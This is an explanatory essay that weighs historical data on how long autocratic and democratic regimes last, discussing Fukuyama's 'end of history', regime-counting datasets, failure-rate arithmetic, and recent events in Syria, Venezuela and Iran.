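# Will Democracies Keep Outlasting Authoritarian States? What the Historical Record Can and Cannot Predict

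## What does the argument from past collapses claim?

The argument from past collapses claims that today's dictatorships will fall as earlier ones did and that democracies will outlast them. Many people draw this conclusion because authoritarian states have repeatedly fallen, including Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the military governments of Latin America, while democracies have multiplied and many have lasted. A government can wait out a hostile dictatorship if it accepts this argument, but otherwise it has to plan for the dictatorship to last.

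The numbers behind the argument are large. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, writing in the magazine Asterisk, counts five electoral democracies in the world in 1900 and 90 in 2022. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Autocracies have always collapsed.
2. Democracies have flourished: there are far more of them than there used to be, and many have lasted.
3. The future will resemble the past.
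4. So democracies will keep outlasting autocracies.

Historians can check premises 1 and 2, but the argument depends mostly on premise 3, which nobody can check in advance. Even if premise 1 is true, a record of collapses counts against autocracy only if democracies collapse less often or later. Most businesses that were trading in 1900 have closed, but that doesn't show that business is a failing kind of organisation.

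### What it is that collapses

"Collapse" is a vague word here, because several different things can come to an end in a dictatorship.

A democracy is a state whose people choose their rulers in free and reasonably fair elections, which requires that most adults can vote and that the opposition can win. An autocracy, or authoritarian state, is any state that is not a democracy. A leader is the person in charge. A regime is the set of formal and informal rules that determine who can rule a country and who chooses its rulers, and it can outlast any one leader. An autocratic spell is an unbroken run of years in which a country is an autocracy, even if several autocratic regimes follow one another during it.

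In Cuba, for example, Fulgencio Batista seized power in 1952 and fled on the first day of 1959, when Fidel Castro's revolutionaries took over. That ended Batista's regime, but Cubans did not get free elections, so the autocratic spell continued. In 2008 Castro passed the presidency to his brother Raúl, which gave Cuba a new leader under the same regime. A count of endings from Batista's takeover through 2008 would therefore include two leaders, one regime and no autocratic spells.

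Researchers compare how durable regimes are using the annual failure rate, which is the probability that a regime that exists at the start of a year ends during it. If 100 regimes exist at the start of a year and four of them end during it, the rate for that year is 4%. Forecasters use such figures as base rates, which measure how often something has happened in a set of past cases. They start with the base rate before making any adjustment for what is unusual about the case at hand.

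### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that dictatorships always lose may mean any of these:

- Every autocratic regime ends.
- Autocratic regimes end sooner than democratic ones.
- Democracy as a type of government gains ground.
- Democracies defeat or outperform rival autocracies.

These claims need different evidence. Whether democracy gains ground depends on what replaces a fallen autocracy, which a list of fallen autocracies doesn't show. In Ecuador in the 1930s, according to Treisman's *Asterisk* essay, mass protests and strikes forced out a president who had won office by fraud, and an unusually free election followed. The winner then declared himself dictator, and the army removed him. An autocratic government had ended, but it had not lost to a rival democracy, and democracy made no lasting gain.

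A hypothetical example shows how some of the four claims can be true while others are false. Suppose there are fifty autocracies and fifty democracies. Autocratic regimes fail at 5% a year and democratic ones at 2%, so they last an average of 20 and 50 years. New autocracies replace nine out of ten fallen autocracies and every fallen democracy. In the first year, about 2.5 autocracies fall, but an average of only 0.25 become democracies, while one democracy is lost. The number of democracies shrinks until gains and losses balance at twenty. Every autocratic regime eventually ends, and on average sooner than democratic ones do, but the number of democracies still falls by more than half.

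Those twenty democracies might still be the richest countries in the world and win all their wars. Conversely, ninety-nine countries could become stable democracies while the hundredth, which is also the strongest, stays under one dictatorship for ever.

People most often cite the fact that dictatorships end, usually to argue that democracy gains ground, but the first only weakly supports the second. Treisman, who studied the episodes since 1800 in which democracy emerged, notes that a dictator's blunders sometimes just produce another dictator, and that this is more likely in poorer countries.

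### Fukuyama's "end of history"

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is "The End of History?", an essay that the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama published in *The National Interest* in the summer of 1989, shortly before communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed. *Have we reached the end of history?* (Fukuyama, 1989), a paper that the RAND Corporation published the same year, suggested that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. Liberal democracy here means elected government that also protects individual rights by law.

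Fukuyama used "history" in the German philosopher Hegel's sense, to mean a single long process in which human societies develop from one form to the next. Its "end" is the form towards which the process leads, so he did not mean that events would stop. Monarchy, fascism and communism had each offered a rival answer to the question of how people should live together. Each had failed, in his view because of defects in the system itself, and no better answer than liberal democracy was in sight. Fukuyama (1992) expanded the essay into a book, *The End of History and the Last Man*, and granted that some countries might never achieve stable democracy, while others might relapse into theocracy or military dictatorship. An occasional coup therefore does not refute him. That is a fair defence against careless critics, but it also makes the thesis hard to test and of little help to anyone who wants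 to know about a particular country in a particular decade.

The book comes closest to the argument from collapses where it describes "enormous weaknesses at the core of the world's seemingly strong dictatorships", on the right as well as the left. It also has a table of liberal democracies. Fukuyama counts 3 in 1790, 13 in 1900, 25 in 1919, 13 again in 1940, 36 in 1960, 30 in 1975 and 61 in 1990. He treats the reverses much as an economist treats recessions, as dips that are compatible with long-run growth. (His figure for 1900 is more than double Treisman's, which is a warning about how far such counts depend on where the author sets the bar.)

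But Fukuyama also offers two causes for the trend. If they are real and lasting, they give premise 3 the support it otherwise lacks.

One cause is modern science. Technology wins wars, so a state that wants to stay independent has to modernise. It also makes possible a level of wealth that people everywhere want. Both pressures push societies towards cities, mass education, central administration and, eventually, capitalism. But Fukuyama acknowledges that they do not push societies all the way to democracy. He points to Bismarck's Germany, Meiji Japan and Singapore in his own day as capitalist countries without political freedom, and he accepts that authoritarian states can sometimes grow at rates democracies cannot reach. He therefore never claimed that democracies outperform their rivals on every measure.

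The other cause has to explain what the first does not, and it is psychological. Besides goods, people want others to recognise their worth and dignity. Plato called the part of the soul behind this desire *thymos*, or spiritedness. Following Hegel, Fukuyama argues that the unequal societies of the past left everyone's desire for recognition unsatisfied, because slaves got none and masters got it only from slaves, whose opinion they did not value. Democracy solves the problem because citizens recognise one another as equals and the state confirms this through rights. As people become richer and better educated, they begin to resent a government that treats them like children, however well it provides for them. On this account, communism lost because it offered defective recognition as well as a weaker economy.

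The theory depends heavily on the link between prosperity and the demand for a say in government, and Fukuyama has since conceded more on this link than on any other part. He still defended it in *After the "end of history"*, a 2006 afterword to a new edition of the book, where he argued that a country with income above roughly $6,000 per head is likely to have a property-owning middle class that wants to take part in politics. Twenty years later he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that China had "really blown that theory apart". China passed that income level years ago, and he sees no great demand from its middle class to open the system up. He allows that repression may be hiding the demand, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether it is hidden or absent, which makes the theory hard to use for forecasting.

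In the 2006 afterword, he also qualifies his view as "only weakly deterministic". He sees a broad trend towards democracy, but thinks leadership and political choice decide what actually happens. He also concedes that the book did not explain where competent states come from, although both growth and democracy depend on them. In an interview that the History News Network reposted as *The man who declared the ‘end of history’ fears for democracy’s future*, he admitted that he originally had no theory of how democracies can go backward. He now tells Mounk that the serious counterargument to his thesis would be a contradiction inside liberal democracy itself, and that this argument is much more plausible today than it was in 1989.

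Fukuyama still holds to the core of his argument. Western Sydney University's *The End of History* summarises an essay for *The Atlantic* in which he finds two lasting weaknesses in states such as Russia and China. Rule by one person or a small group leads to bad decisions in the long run, and support from people who have no part in politics can disappear at any moment. He also doubts that other countries could copy the Chinese system, because so much of it depends on China's own culture. These claims are about how autocracies work, so they are easier to test against evidence than a claim about the direction of History.

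### Two doubts

Even someone who accepts every date in the record has two main reasons to distrust the inference. First, the democratic part of the record is short. States have existed for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for perhaps two hundred of them. Fukuyama replies that cars and giant cities are just as new, and that nobody expects those to disappear. That reply holds if whatever produced democracy is as firmly in place as whatever produced cars, which is the point in dispute. Second, technology may alter state capacity, meaning a government's ability to learn what is happening in its territory and to carry out its decisions there. If past dictators fell partly because they could not see a revolt coming or could not rely on soldiers to stop it, then better surveillance and automated force might remove those weaknesses and make past collapses a poor guide to future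 ones. Fukuyama accepts the general point. In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he said that there can be no end of history "unless you have an end of technological development", and he declined to predict whether artificial intelligence would help or hurt democracy in China.

### Ten, fifty or five hundred years

How much these doubts matter depends on how far ahead we forecast. If a regime faces the same failure rate *h* every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For a realistic order of magnitude, Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, estimated from two centuries of data that a country with the most autocratic score on a standard scale has a 97.5% chance of keeping that score the next year. The other 2.5% is only a rough stand-in for a failure rate, because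 a regime can survive a small change in its score, and one full autocracy can replace another with the same score. The table compares it with a much lower, invented rate.

| Annual failure rate | Alive after 10 years | Alive after 50 years | Alive after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% | about 3 in a million |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Over ten years, most regimes survive at either rate, so a useful forecast has to identify the few that will not. For that, a ruler's health or a split in the army is probably better evidence than any trend since 1790.

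Fifty years is long enough for almost every current leader to die and for technology to change a good deal. Fukuyama judges his own view over a similar period. He told Mounk that he will say he was wrong if, within fifty years or even a generation, the United States has decayed into "messy anarchy" while China still leads the world. Even the direction of a forecast can depend on the date. When Klimm projected the historical pattern forward from 2018, the share of autocracies rose until 2063 and only then began to fall, so the forecast is pessimistic for 2050 but optimistic for the centuries that follow.

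Any given autocracy will probably end within five hundred years, but so will any given democracy. A democracy with an annual failure rate of just 1% has less than a one in a hundred chance of lasting that long. The outcome over five centuries depends more on which type of government keeps replacing the regimes that fall, and on whether some regime manages to stop falling. As the table shows, cutting the annual failure rate from 2.5% to 0.1% adds about 21 percentage points to a regime's chance of surviving a decade, which observers could easily mistake for luck. Over five centuries, the same cut makes survival probable when it would otherwise be almost impossible.

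## Have authoritarian regimes always collapsed?

Not all authoritarian regimes have collapsed. Dozens are in power today, and a few are older than almost everyone they govern. The record does support the weaker claim that most autocratic regimes in history have ended. To say how many ended, how quickly and what replaced them, researchers first have to decide what counts as one regime. Two teams of political scientists have done this for most of the world and reached very different totals.

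### Two ways of counting

*New Data Set*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, lists 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Fifty-four were still in power in 2010, so about four in five had ended.

Under their rules, an autocratic regime begins when someone takes power without winning a reasonably fair and competitive election. It can also begin when an elected government restricts later competition, or when the army bars popular parties from standing or dictates important policies. It ends when the incumbents lose a competitive election and the winner takes office, or when force removes them and a different regime takes over. Rulers can also end their own regime by changing the rules so much that a different group can supply the leaders or make policy.

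This scheme identifies a regime mainly by the small group that really makes the decisions. If one general ousts another from the same inner circle, the regime continues, but if he brings in a different faction or ethnic group, a new regime has begun, even though a general is still in charge. Soldiers and former soldiers ran Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, and Geddes and colleagues divide those years among three regimes: an alliance of populist officers and civilian groups, a junta of senior commanders from 1969, and the personal rule of Hugo Banzer from 1971.

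The other dataset is much larger. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers 197 territories, including some colonies, from 1789 onward. Its Historical Regimes Data held about 1,900 regimes in 2018 and now holds more than 2,000. Djuve and colleagues define a regime in nearly the same way as Geddes and colleagues, but they count smaller changes as the end of one. For example, they record a new regime when a country with contested elections extends the vote from men to all adults. They also include democracies, so the 2,000 regimes are not all dictatorships. For the years and countries in both datasets, Djuve and colleagues have 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues have 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy.

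Iran shows how much the number of regimes depends on the threshold for counting a new one. Geddes and colleagues count two since 1925: the Pahlavi monarchy, which passed from father to son and lasted until 1979, and the Islamic Republic. Djuve and colleagues count five. They split the monarchy at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of August 1953, which removed Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq. In their judgement, personal rule by a shah is a different regime from one in which an elected prime minister has real power. They also count the eleven weeks between the Shah's flight in January 1979 and the declaration of the Islamic Republic on 1 April as a separate regime.

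Iran has had either one regime breakdown since 1925 or four, depending on whose counting rules we use. If we count only the end of a continuous period of autocracy, it has had none, because no democracy has interrupted autocratic rule. Geddes and colleagues point out that the 1979 revolution would count as democratisation under a method some researchers use, which dates regime changes by jumps of three points or more on Polity, a 21-point scale of how democratic a country is.

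The higher threshold is probably closer to what people have in mind when they ask whether a hostile government will give way to a different one. But the list covers only 65 years. It starts in 1946, so it leaves out the collapse of Nazi Germany, and most of it falls within the Cold War, when each superpower propped up friendly dictators.

### What follows the fall of a dictator

When a dictator loses power, the regime can survive, a new autocracy can replace it, or the country can become a democracy. Geddes and colleagues give an example of each. In Egypt, the regime survived after Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, and Hosni Mubarak, another officer from the same circle, took over. In Iran, clerics built a new autocracy after protests drove out the Shah. In Tunisia, members of the old elite helped set up a democracy after protests drove out Zine Ben Ali in 2011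 (it lasted about ten years).

Egypt's outcome is the most common. About 55% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War left the regime in place. More than half of the regimes that did break down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

Observers can easily misjudge the strength of autocracy by focusing on leaders, as news coverage does, because leaders are less durable than autocratic regimes or unbroken spells of autocracy. In the same data, an autocratic leader lasts about seven years on average before being ousted. The median autocratic regime lasts 14 years, and the median autocratic spell lasts 23 or 28 years, depending on how democracy is defined.

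Breakdowns led to democracy more often after 1990 than these averages suggest. In that period, about two thirds of the breakdowns of dominant-party regimes, in which a ruling party controls policy and appointments, led to democracy. So did about half of the breakdowns of personalist regimes, in which one leader controls both. This supports the optimists' case, although the figures cover only two decades.

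Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgents or invaders gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that this comparison does not prove that force prevents democracy. Countries whose rulers agree to negotiate may have had better prospects for democracy to begin with.

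### How regimes end

In *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig attribute roughly half of all regime breakdowns since the French Revolution to coups and foreign interventions, and only about 5% to popular revolts. Regimes also commonly end through changes that their rulers at least partly guide, as in Spain after Franco's death. The shares of these endings have shifted over time, with coups and uprisings coming in waves.

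The 5% figure probably understates the role of mass revolts. Djuve and colleagues give each breakdown one main cause, so if a mass revolt prompts the army to step in, they have to choose between the revolt and the coup. They do record all the contributing causes in a separate variable. Their figures also include democracies, which crowds seldom bring down. Even so, a forecaster who looks only for mass revolts will miss most of the ways a regime can end.

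Some authoritarian regimes end without really collapsing. Military regimes, in which officers rule collectively, more often than not leave power without coercion. Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, argue that many short-lived juntas, such as those in Turkey and Honduras, did not strictly fail, because they returned to barracks once the emergency was over, as they had promised.

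Personalist dictators rarely leave so peacefully, and force accounts for more than 80% of their regimes' endings. They have good reason to hold on to power. Geddes and colleagues find that 69% of personalist leaders face exile, prison or death after losing it, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

### How long they last

Failure rates differ greatly between types of autocracy. Geddes and colleagues put the annual rate at about 2% for monarchies in which the monarch actually rules and about 13% for military regimes. Across all types, their data include 226 endings in 4,587 years of autocratic rule, added up across countries, for an average of roughly 4.9% a year.

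If a regime has the same chance *h* of failing each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. That chance falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *h*) years, which is about 34 years for monarchies and 5 for military regimes.

| Annual failure rate | Median life | Alive after 50 years | Alive after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 36% | 13% |
| 4.9% (rough average) | 14 years | 8% | 0.7% |
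| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |

The middle row matches the 14-year median that Geddes and colleagues report, which suggests that a constant rate is an acceptable approximation for autocracies as a whole.

The figure for monarchies is much less certain than it looks because it comes from just 19 monarchies, 12 of which collapsed during the period. Twelve collapses at 2% a year imply about 600 years of observation across all the monarchies combined. A true rate anywhere between about 1% and 3.5% could easily have produced 12 collapses in that time by chance, so the median life of a monarchy could be anywhere from 20 to 69 years.

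Kailitz and Stockemer, who classify regimes by how they justify their rule, get different numbers. For a hypothetical country in the 1990s with typical wealth and growth, they estimate annual failure rates of 3.6% for monarchies, 4.9% for communist regimes and 27% for military ones. When they also account for repression and whether the country has a legislature, using a smaller dataset that starts in the 1970s, their estimate for military regimes drops to 4%. The two studies agree that monarchies last much longer than juntas, but neither 13% nor 27% should be treated as a fixed rate.

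When durable and fragile regimes are mixed, their average failure rate also falls as the group ages, because the fragile ones tend to fail sooner. Suppose that 50 regimes fail at 2% a year and another 50 at 13%, for an initial average of 7.5%. After twenty years, about 33 of the durable regimes are left but only three of the fragile ones, so the average has dropped to about 3%, even though no regime has become stronger. A forecaster who applies the average for all autocracies to a regime that has already lasted 70 years will therefore probably overestimate its risk.

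### The regimes that have not ended

As of December 2026, the Saudi monarchy has lasted 94 years since the kingdom's unification in 1932. North Korea's regime has lasted 78 years and China's 77, both longer than the Soviet regime's 74. Cuba's regime was 67 years old in July 2026, when *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) described it as reforming its economy under pressure from Washington. Oman's sultanate has survived for centuries without a major interruption, according to Djuve and colleagues.

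Nobody knows how long the surviving regimes will last. Statisticians call this gap in the data censoring, and it makes simple averages misleading. In an imaginary group of five regimes, three ended after 5, 10 and 15 years, and two are still in power after 77 and 94. Averaging only the three that ended gives a lifespan of 10 years, but it leaves out the two that lasted longest. Treating the survivors' current ages as final gives an average of about 40 years, which is still too low because both will last longer than they have so far.

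Two methods avoid this problem. One is to report the median, which is 15 years in this example whatever happens to the survivors. The other is to divide the number of endings by the total number of years in which each regime could have ended, including the survivors' years so far. In this example, that gives three endings in 201 years, or 1.5% a year.

A dataset's start date causes a similar problem. A dataset that begins in 1946 includes old monarchies that had survived until then but leaves out those that had already fallen. Unless researchers correct for this, monarchies will look more durable than they were.

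A few very old autocracies are not surprising, because even at the average failure rate of 4.9% a year, about one regime in fifty would reach 77. But some earlier autocracies lasted far longer. Djuve and colleagues date Japan's Tokugawa regime, under which a line of military rulers called shoguns governed the country, from the end of the siege of Osaka in January 1615. It lasted 253 years, until 1868. At a constant failure rate of 2% a year, fewer than one regime in a hundred would last that long.

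Like other past regimes, the Tokugawa regime eventually fell. Someone who predicted its fall in 1700 would have been right, but it lasted another 168 years. Djuve and colleagues begin their paper with "All political regimes eventually die", although their own data include a category for regimes that still exist.

The claim that past authoritarian regimes have always collapsed is close to a tautology, because we call a regime past only once it has ended. The same is true of past democracies, such as France's Fourth Republic, which gave way to the Fifth in 1958. The claim also leaves open how quickly regimes collapse, since any constant failure rate above zero eventually ends a regime. Someone deciding whether to wait out a dictatorship needs to know that rate, which cannot be worked out from a list of collapsed regimes alone.

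### Syria, Venezuela and Iran

Between December 2024 and February 2026, the rulers of three long-standing autocracies were removed by force. The outcome differs in each country when the fall of a leader is distinguished from the end of a regime or of an autocratic spell.

Syria's regime ended in December 2024, when rebels under Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Bashar al-Assad after more than 13 years of civil war and over half a century of Assad family rule. The new authorities dissolved the old legislature and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria's president finalizes first post-Assad parliament*, adopted a temporary constitutional declaration for a five-year transition.

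It is unclear whether Syria's autocratic spell has ended. Sharaa appointed an electoral commission, which appointed the local committees that chose two thirds of the new parliament's 210 members. He then named the remaining third himself. Officials say the war left them without reliable population records or voter rolls, while critics quoted in Ammon News' *New Syrian parliament meets for first time in Damascus* (2026) object that the system gave the executive extensive control. The parliament, which has limited powers, first met on 12 July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *New Syrian Parliament meets for first time in Damascus* (2026), Sharaa supports general elections once infrastructure and documentation allow.

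Geddes and colleagues have a separate category for provisional governments overseeing a transition to democracy, and a generous coder might put Syria there for now. But until Syrians can vote their new rulers out, it is hard to call the old regime's fall a gain for democracy, and the record of violent overthrows is discouraging. Syria also shows how hard it is to predict when a regime will fall. Their 2014 article described the Syrian regime as "falling as we write", but it lasted more than ten years longer.

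Venezuela's regime appears so far to have survived the loss of its leader. An American raid removed Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. On 29 October she promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but did not say when they would take place (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*).

In MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026), she argues that she should lead the transition because it needs "someone who knows the inner workings of the Venezuelan state deeply". That may be true, but it also describes a regime insider, and under the rules of Geddes and colleagues, a regime continues if the successor comes from the same inner circle. Kaire thinks that Maduro's removal might even give insiders more independence and influence than before. If the opposition won a competitive election and actually took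 power, both the regime and the autocratic spell would end.

Iran is harder to classify. A US-Israeli strike on 28 February 2026 killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. His son Mojtaba succeeded him a week later (Hafezi and McDowall 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). Formally, the 47-year-old regime has only changed leaders, much as it did in 1989. But both datasets also give weight to the informal rules about who really governs, and observers disagree about what those rules are.

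Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, argues that Mojtaba Khamenei is consolidating power, although he has not appeared in public since the strike and communicates through written messages and deputies. In August, Khamenei chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards during the Iran-Iraq war, to run the council responsible for national security. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026) gives nearly the opposite account, in which six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominate decisions. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) also described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making decisions. Al Nuaimi (2026), in *Iran’s next opposition will come from inside its shrinking regime*, sees the Revolutionary Guards redefining who belongs in the inner circle.

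If the Guards now decide who can lead Iran, the country may have a new regime under the old name, by the rules of Geddes and colleagues. For now it seems safer to assume that the old regime has survived, since the office of supreme leader remains and a Khamenei holds it. But this is a guess, because outsiders cannot observe these arrangements.

Even people inside a regime may not know who holds final authority. The political scientist James Loxton told Mounk, in *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators*, that for most of Chile's dictatorship it was unclear whether General Pinochet or the junta had the final word. This became clear in 1988, when Pinochet lost a plebiscite on staying in power and wanted to overturn the result, but the other members of the junta refused. Until a similar dispute shows who can overrule whom in Tehran, researchers will not be able to say with confidence whether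 the Islamic Republic ended in 2026, at the age of 46, or survived the killing of its leader.

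## Have democracies lasted longer than autocracies?

Democracies in rich countries have lasted much longer than most autocracies, but democracies in poor countries have often been just as short-lived. The overall comparison depends on which democracies a study includes and what it counts as the end of one.

The result least favorable to democracy comes from *Cliophysics* (Cherif and Barley, 2010). Using data for 1946 to 2008, *Cliophysics* divided the Polity scale into thirds and calculated the average lifespan of regimes in each third.

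| Type of regime | Average duration | 95% confidence interval | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10.65 years | 9.75 to 11.56 | 164 |
| Mixed regimes | 5.04 years | 5.02 to 5.07 | 53 |
| Democracies | 10.20 years | 8.42 to 11.99 | 78 |

The interval for democracies contains the whole of the interval for autocracies, so the gap of less than half a year tells us nothing. (The interval for mixed regimes is implausibly narrow for 53 cases, although other studies agree that these regimes are short-lived.)

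But Cherif and Barley report that full democracies outlast full autocracies when they compare only the two ends of the scale. Their top third includes some weaker cases because it begins at about 3.3 on Polity's usual scale from −10 to +10, while most researchers require a score of 6 before they call a state a democracy. Censoring also matters, because many of the democracies that appeared after 1989 still existed in 2008 and were less than twenty years old. Studies of longer periods are more favorable to democracy. Klimm's model of two centuries of Polity scores estimates a mean lifetime of 337 years for full democracies and 84 years for full autocracies.

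The average duration may also be the wrong measure. According to *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (2026), the time countries spend near one set of institutions varies so widely that the average is close to the point where it would no longer settle on a stable value as more data are added. A few very long spells dominate the total, so a study that covers more centuries will tend to report a longer average because it can include longer spells.

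### Why mixed regimes are the least durable

Mixed regimes, or semi-democracies, combine democratic and autocratic features, such as an elected assembly under an unelected ruler. Nygård and Knutsen (2015), in *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival*, set out to show that these regimes did not deserve their reputation for instability.

They suspected that rulers liberalise when already in trouble. In 1991, Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire faced popular unrest and army mutinies, so he legalised other parties and promised free elections, then reversed course a couple of years later. Friedrich Wilhelm IV of Prussia allowed an elected assembly during the riots of 1848 and dissolved it within eight months. If these cases are typical, turmoil produces mixed regimes, and the same turmoil would have shortened the life of any other regime in their position.

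Nygård and Knutsen tested this on global data going back to the early twentieth century. After accounting for earlier unrest and instability, they still found that mixed regimes were less durable. Other features of these regimes, such as the lack of a dominant party or of hereditary succession, didn't explain the difference either.

Nygård and Knutsen also checked whether the scales themselves create the gap in durability between mixed regimes and others. A regime with the highest possible score cannot register further improvement, and one with the lowest cannot register further repression, so both may look more stable than they are. Of the 7,018 regime-years in the data, 1,077 were at one of these limits. The limits didn't explain the gap, and Nygård and Knutsen concluded, to their surprise, that mixed regimes are inherently less durable than autocracies or democracies.

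A mixed regime that becomes a full democracy also counts as having ended. But changes towards democracy were about as likely in autocracies as in mixed regimes, which suggests that most of the extra endings among mixed regimes were changes towards autocracy. A dictator who starts holding half-free elections therefore puts the regime at risk without making democracy much more likely.

"Inherently" may be too strong, though. *Critical dynamics* also maps how stability changed over successive thirty-year windows, and finds an early zone of fairly stable hybrid regimes that disappeared around the mid-twentieth century.

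### When an advance in democracy counts as a breakdown

Some of the "breakdowns" in the largest regime dataset are advances in democracy. Djuve and colleagues count the extension of the vote to all adults as the start of a new regime, so giving women the vote can end the old one. In 1971, Swiss men agreed to let women vote in federal elections. Applied literally, this rule means that one Swiss regime ended that year and another began, although nobody overthrew the government and competitive elections continued.

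Suppose a country holds contested elections from 1870 to 2020 and gives women the vote in 1920. The dataset would record two regimes, lasting 75 years on average, and one breakdown. But no democracy failed, because the country either had been a democracy since 1870, if contested elections are enough, or became one in 1920, if most adults must be able to vote.

This rule is sensible for studying how the rules of politics change, which is the dataset's purpose. But a failure rate for democracies should count only the endings in which free elections stopped.

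### Two groups of democracies

Even a clean list of democratic failures can mislead if some democracies were never in much danger. The political scientist Milan Svolik built a model around this possibility in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, an article of 2008. It assumes that some democracies are consolidated, meaning practically immune to a return to dictatorship, while the rest remain at risk. If *π* is the share that is consolidated and *R*(*t*) is the chance that an at-risk democracy survives *t* years, then the share of all democracies still alive after *t* years is

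*S*(*t*) = *π* + (1 − *π*) × *R*(*t*)

An at-risk democracy that has survived by luck looks the same as a consolidated one, so the model uses the timing of failures to estimate how many belong to each group. If many democracies fail early and then failures almost stop, most of the survivors were probably never at risk. Medical statisticians use the same method to separate patients who are cured from those who have not relapsed yet.

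Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 new democracies are consolidated and have no risk of failing, while each of the other 60 has an 8% risk every year. The average failure rate falls from 4.8% at the start to 1.8% after twenty years and 0.4% after forty, as it would fall over time in any mixture of durable and fragile regimes. Over the same period, the chance that a surviving democracy is consolidated rises from 40% to 78% and then 95%. Each democracy's own risk stays at either 8% or zero throughout, so the average never describes the risk to any actual democracy.

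Svolik found that whether a democracy consolidates depends on the country's level of economic development, its type of executive, and the type of dictatorship that came before, but only recessions affected when an unconsolidated democracy would fall. By his estimates, many existing democracies were already consolidated, and earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk of breakdown in a democracy's first years and overestimated it later on.

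The main weakness of Svolik's model is the idea that some democracies are immune to failure, because no record can distinguish a risk of zero from a very small one, or from a danger that has not come up yet. Another explanation for why old democracies seldom fail is that democracies grow stronger with age. If so, a shaky democracy becomes safer by surviving, whereas in the model its survival only gives outsiders a better idea of whether it was immune all along.

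### The income finding

The best-known predictor of democratic survival is national income. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset pointed out the connection in 1959. In 1997, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi wrote that, excluding major fuel exporters, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975.

Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, tested the finding on 235 democratic spells between 1920 and 2019. Their model estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that a democracy breaks down in a given year. It excludes oil income from national income because oil income doesn't seem to protect democracy the way other income does. The first two columns of the table give their results for an average electoral democracy in the early twenty-first century, and the third converts them into a constant annual rate.

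| Income per head | Chance of surviving 20 years | Annual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | slightly over one in three | about 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

It is fairer to compare these rates with the rate for unbroken spells of autocracy than with the rate for individual autocratic regimes. Autocratic regimes ended at a rate of 4.9% a year after 1946, but many ended only because another autocracy replaced them, whereas a democratic spell continues when a new party takes over. Unbroken spells of autocracy have a median length of 23 or 28 years, which implies that between 2.4% and 3% end each year. A democracy with an income of about $5,000 per head is roughly as durable as the typical autocratic spell. Poorer democracies are more fragile, and a democracy at $20,000 is more than ten times as durable as that spell.

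Przeworski and Limongi's threshold, Argentina's 1975 income, now has exceptions, including Turkey and the Maldives. Turkey had stopped being an electoral democracy by 2018 at the latest, although it was about 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Brownlee and Miao treat the link between income and democratic survival as a strong probability, and point out that 73% of the breakdowns between 2000 and 2019 happened in countries with incomes below $6,602, less than half of Argentina's 1975 level.

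### How much danger are rich democracies in?

Treisman (2023) argues in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* that fears of a global slide into autocracy are premature. His 2021 draft, *Is democracy in danger?*, sets out the calculations. He used four measures of democracy and estimated how the risk of failure depends on income, growth, years of democratic experience and several other factors. Income, growth and experience predicted survival most consistently.

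For a country with the characteristics of the United States, the estimated annual risk of ceasing to be a democracy was 0.04% on the Polity measure and 0.07% on that of V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of experts to rate political systems. By the Polity estimates, democracy was 115 times more likely to fail in Germany in 1932 than in the United States in 2018, and 234 times more likely to fail in Chile in 1972, the year before its coup. The estimated risk that the United States would lose its top rating of "free" from the American organisation Freedom House was higher, at 0.6% a year. If these rates stayed constant for fifty years, the total risk would be about 2% on Polity's measure but 26% on Freedom House's.

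Treisman also checked whether democracies have been failing unusually often. He used a model based only on income and state capacity, with data up to 1999, to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. The model predicted 22 failures on the Polity measure, and there were 22. It predicted 24 on Freedom House's measure, where there were 22, and 19 on V-Dem's, where there were 40. He attributes the failures to democracy's spread after the 1970s to many poor countries, some of which were always likely to relapse. This explanation is fairly convincing for three of his four measures, but for V-Dem he could match the total only by adding growth and several signs of fragility to the model.

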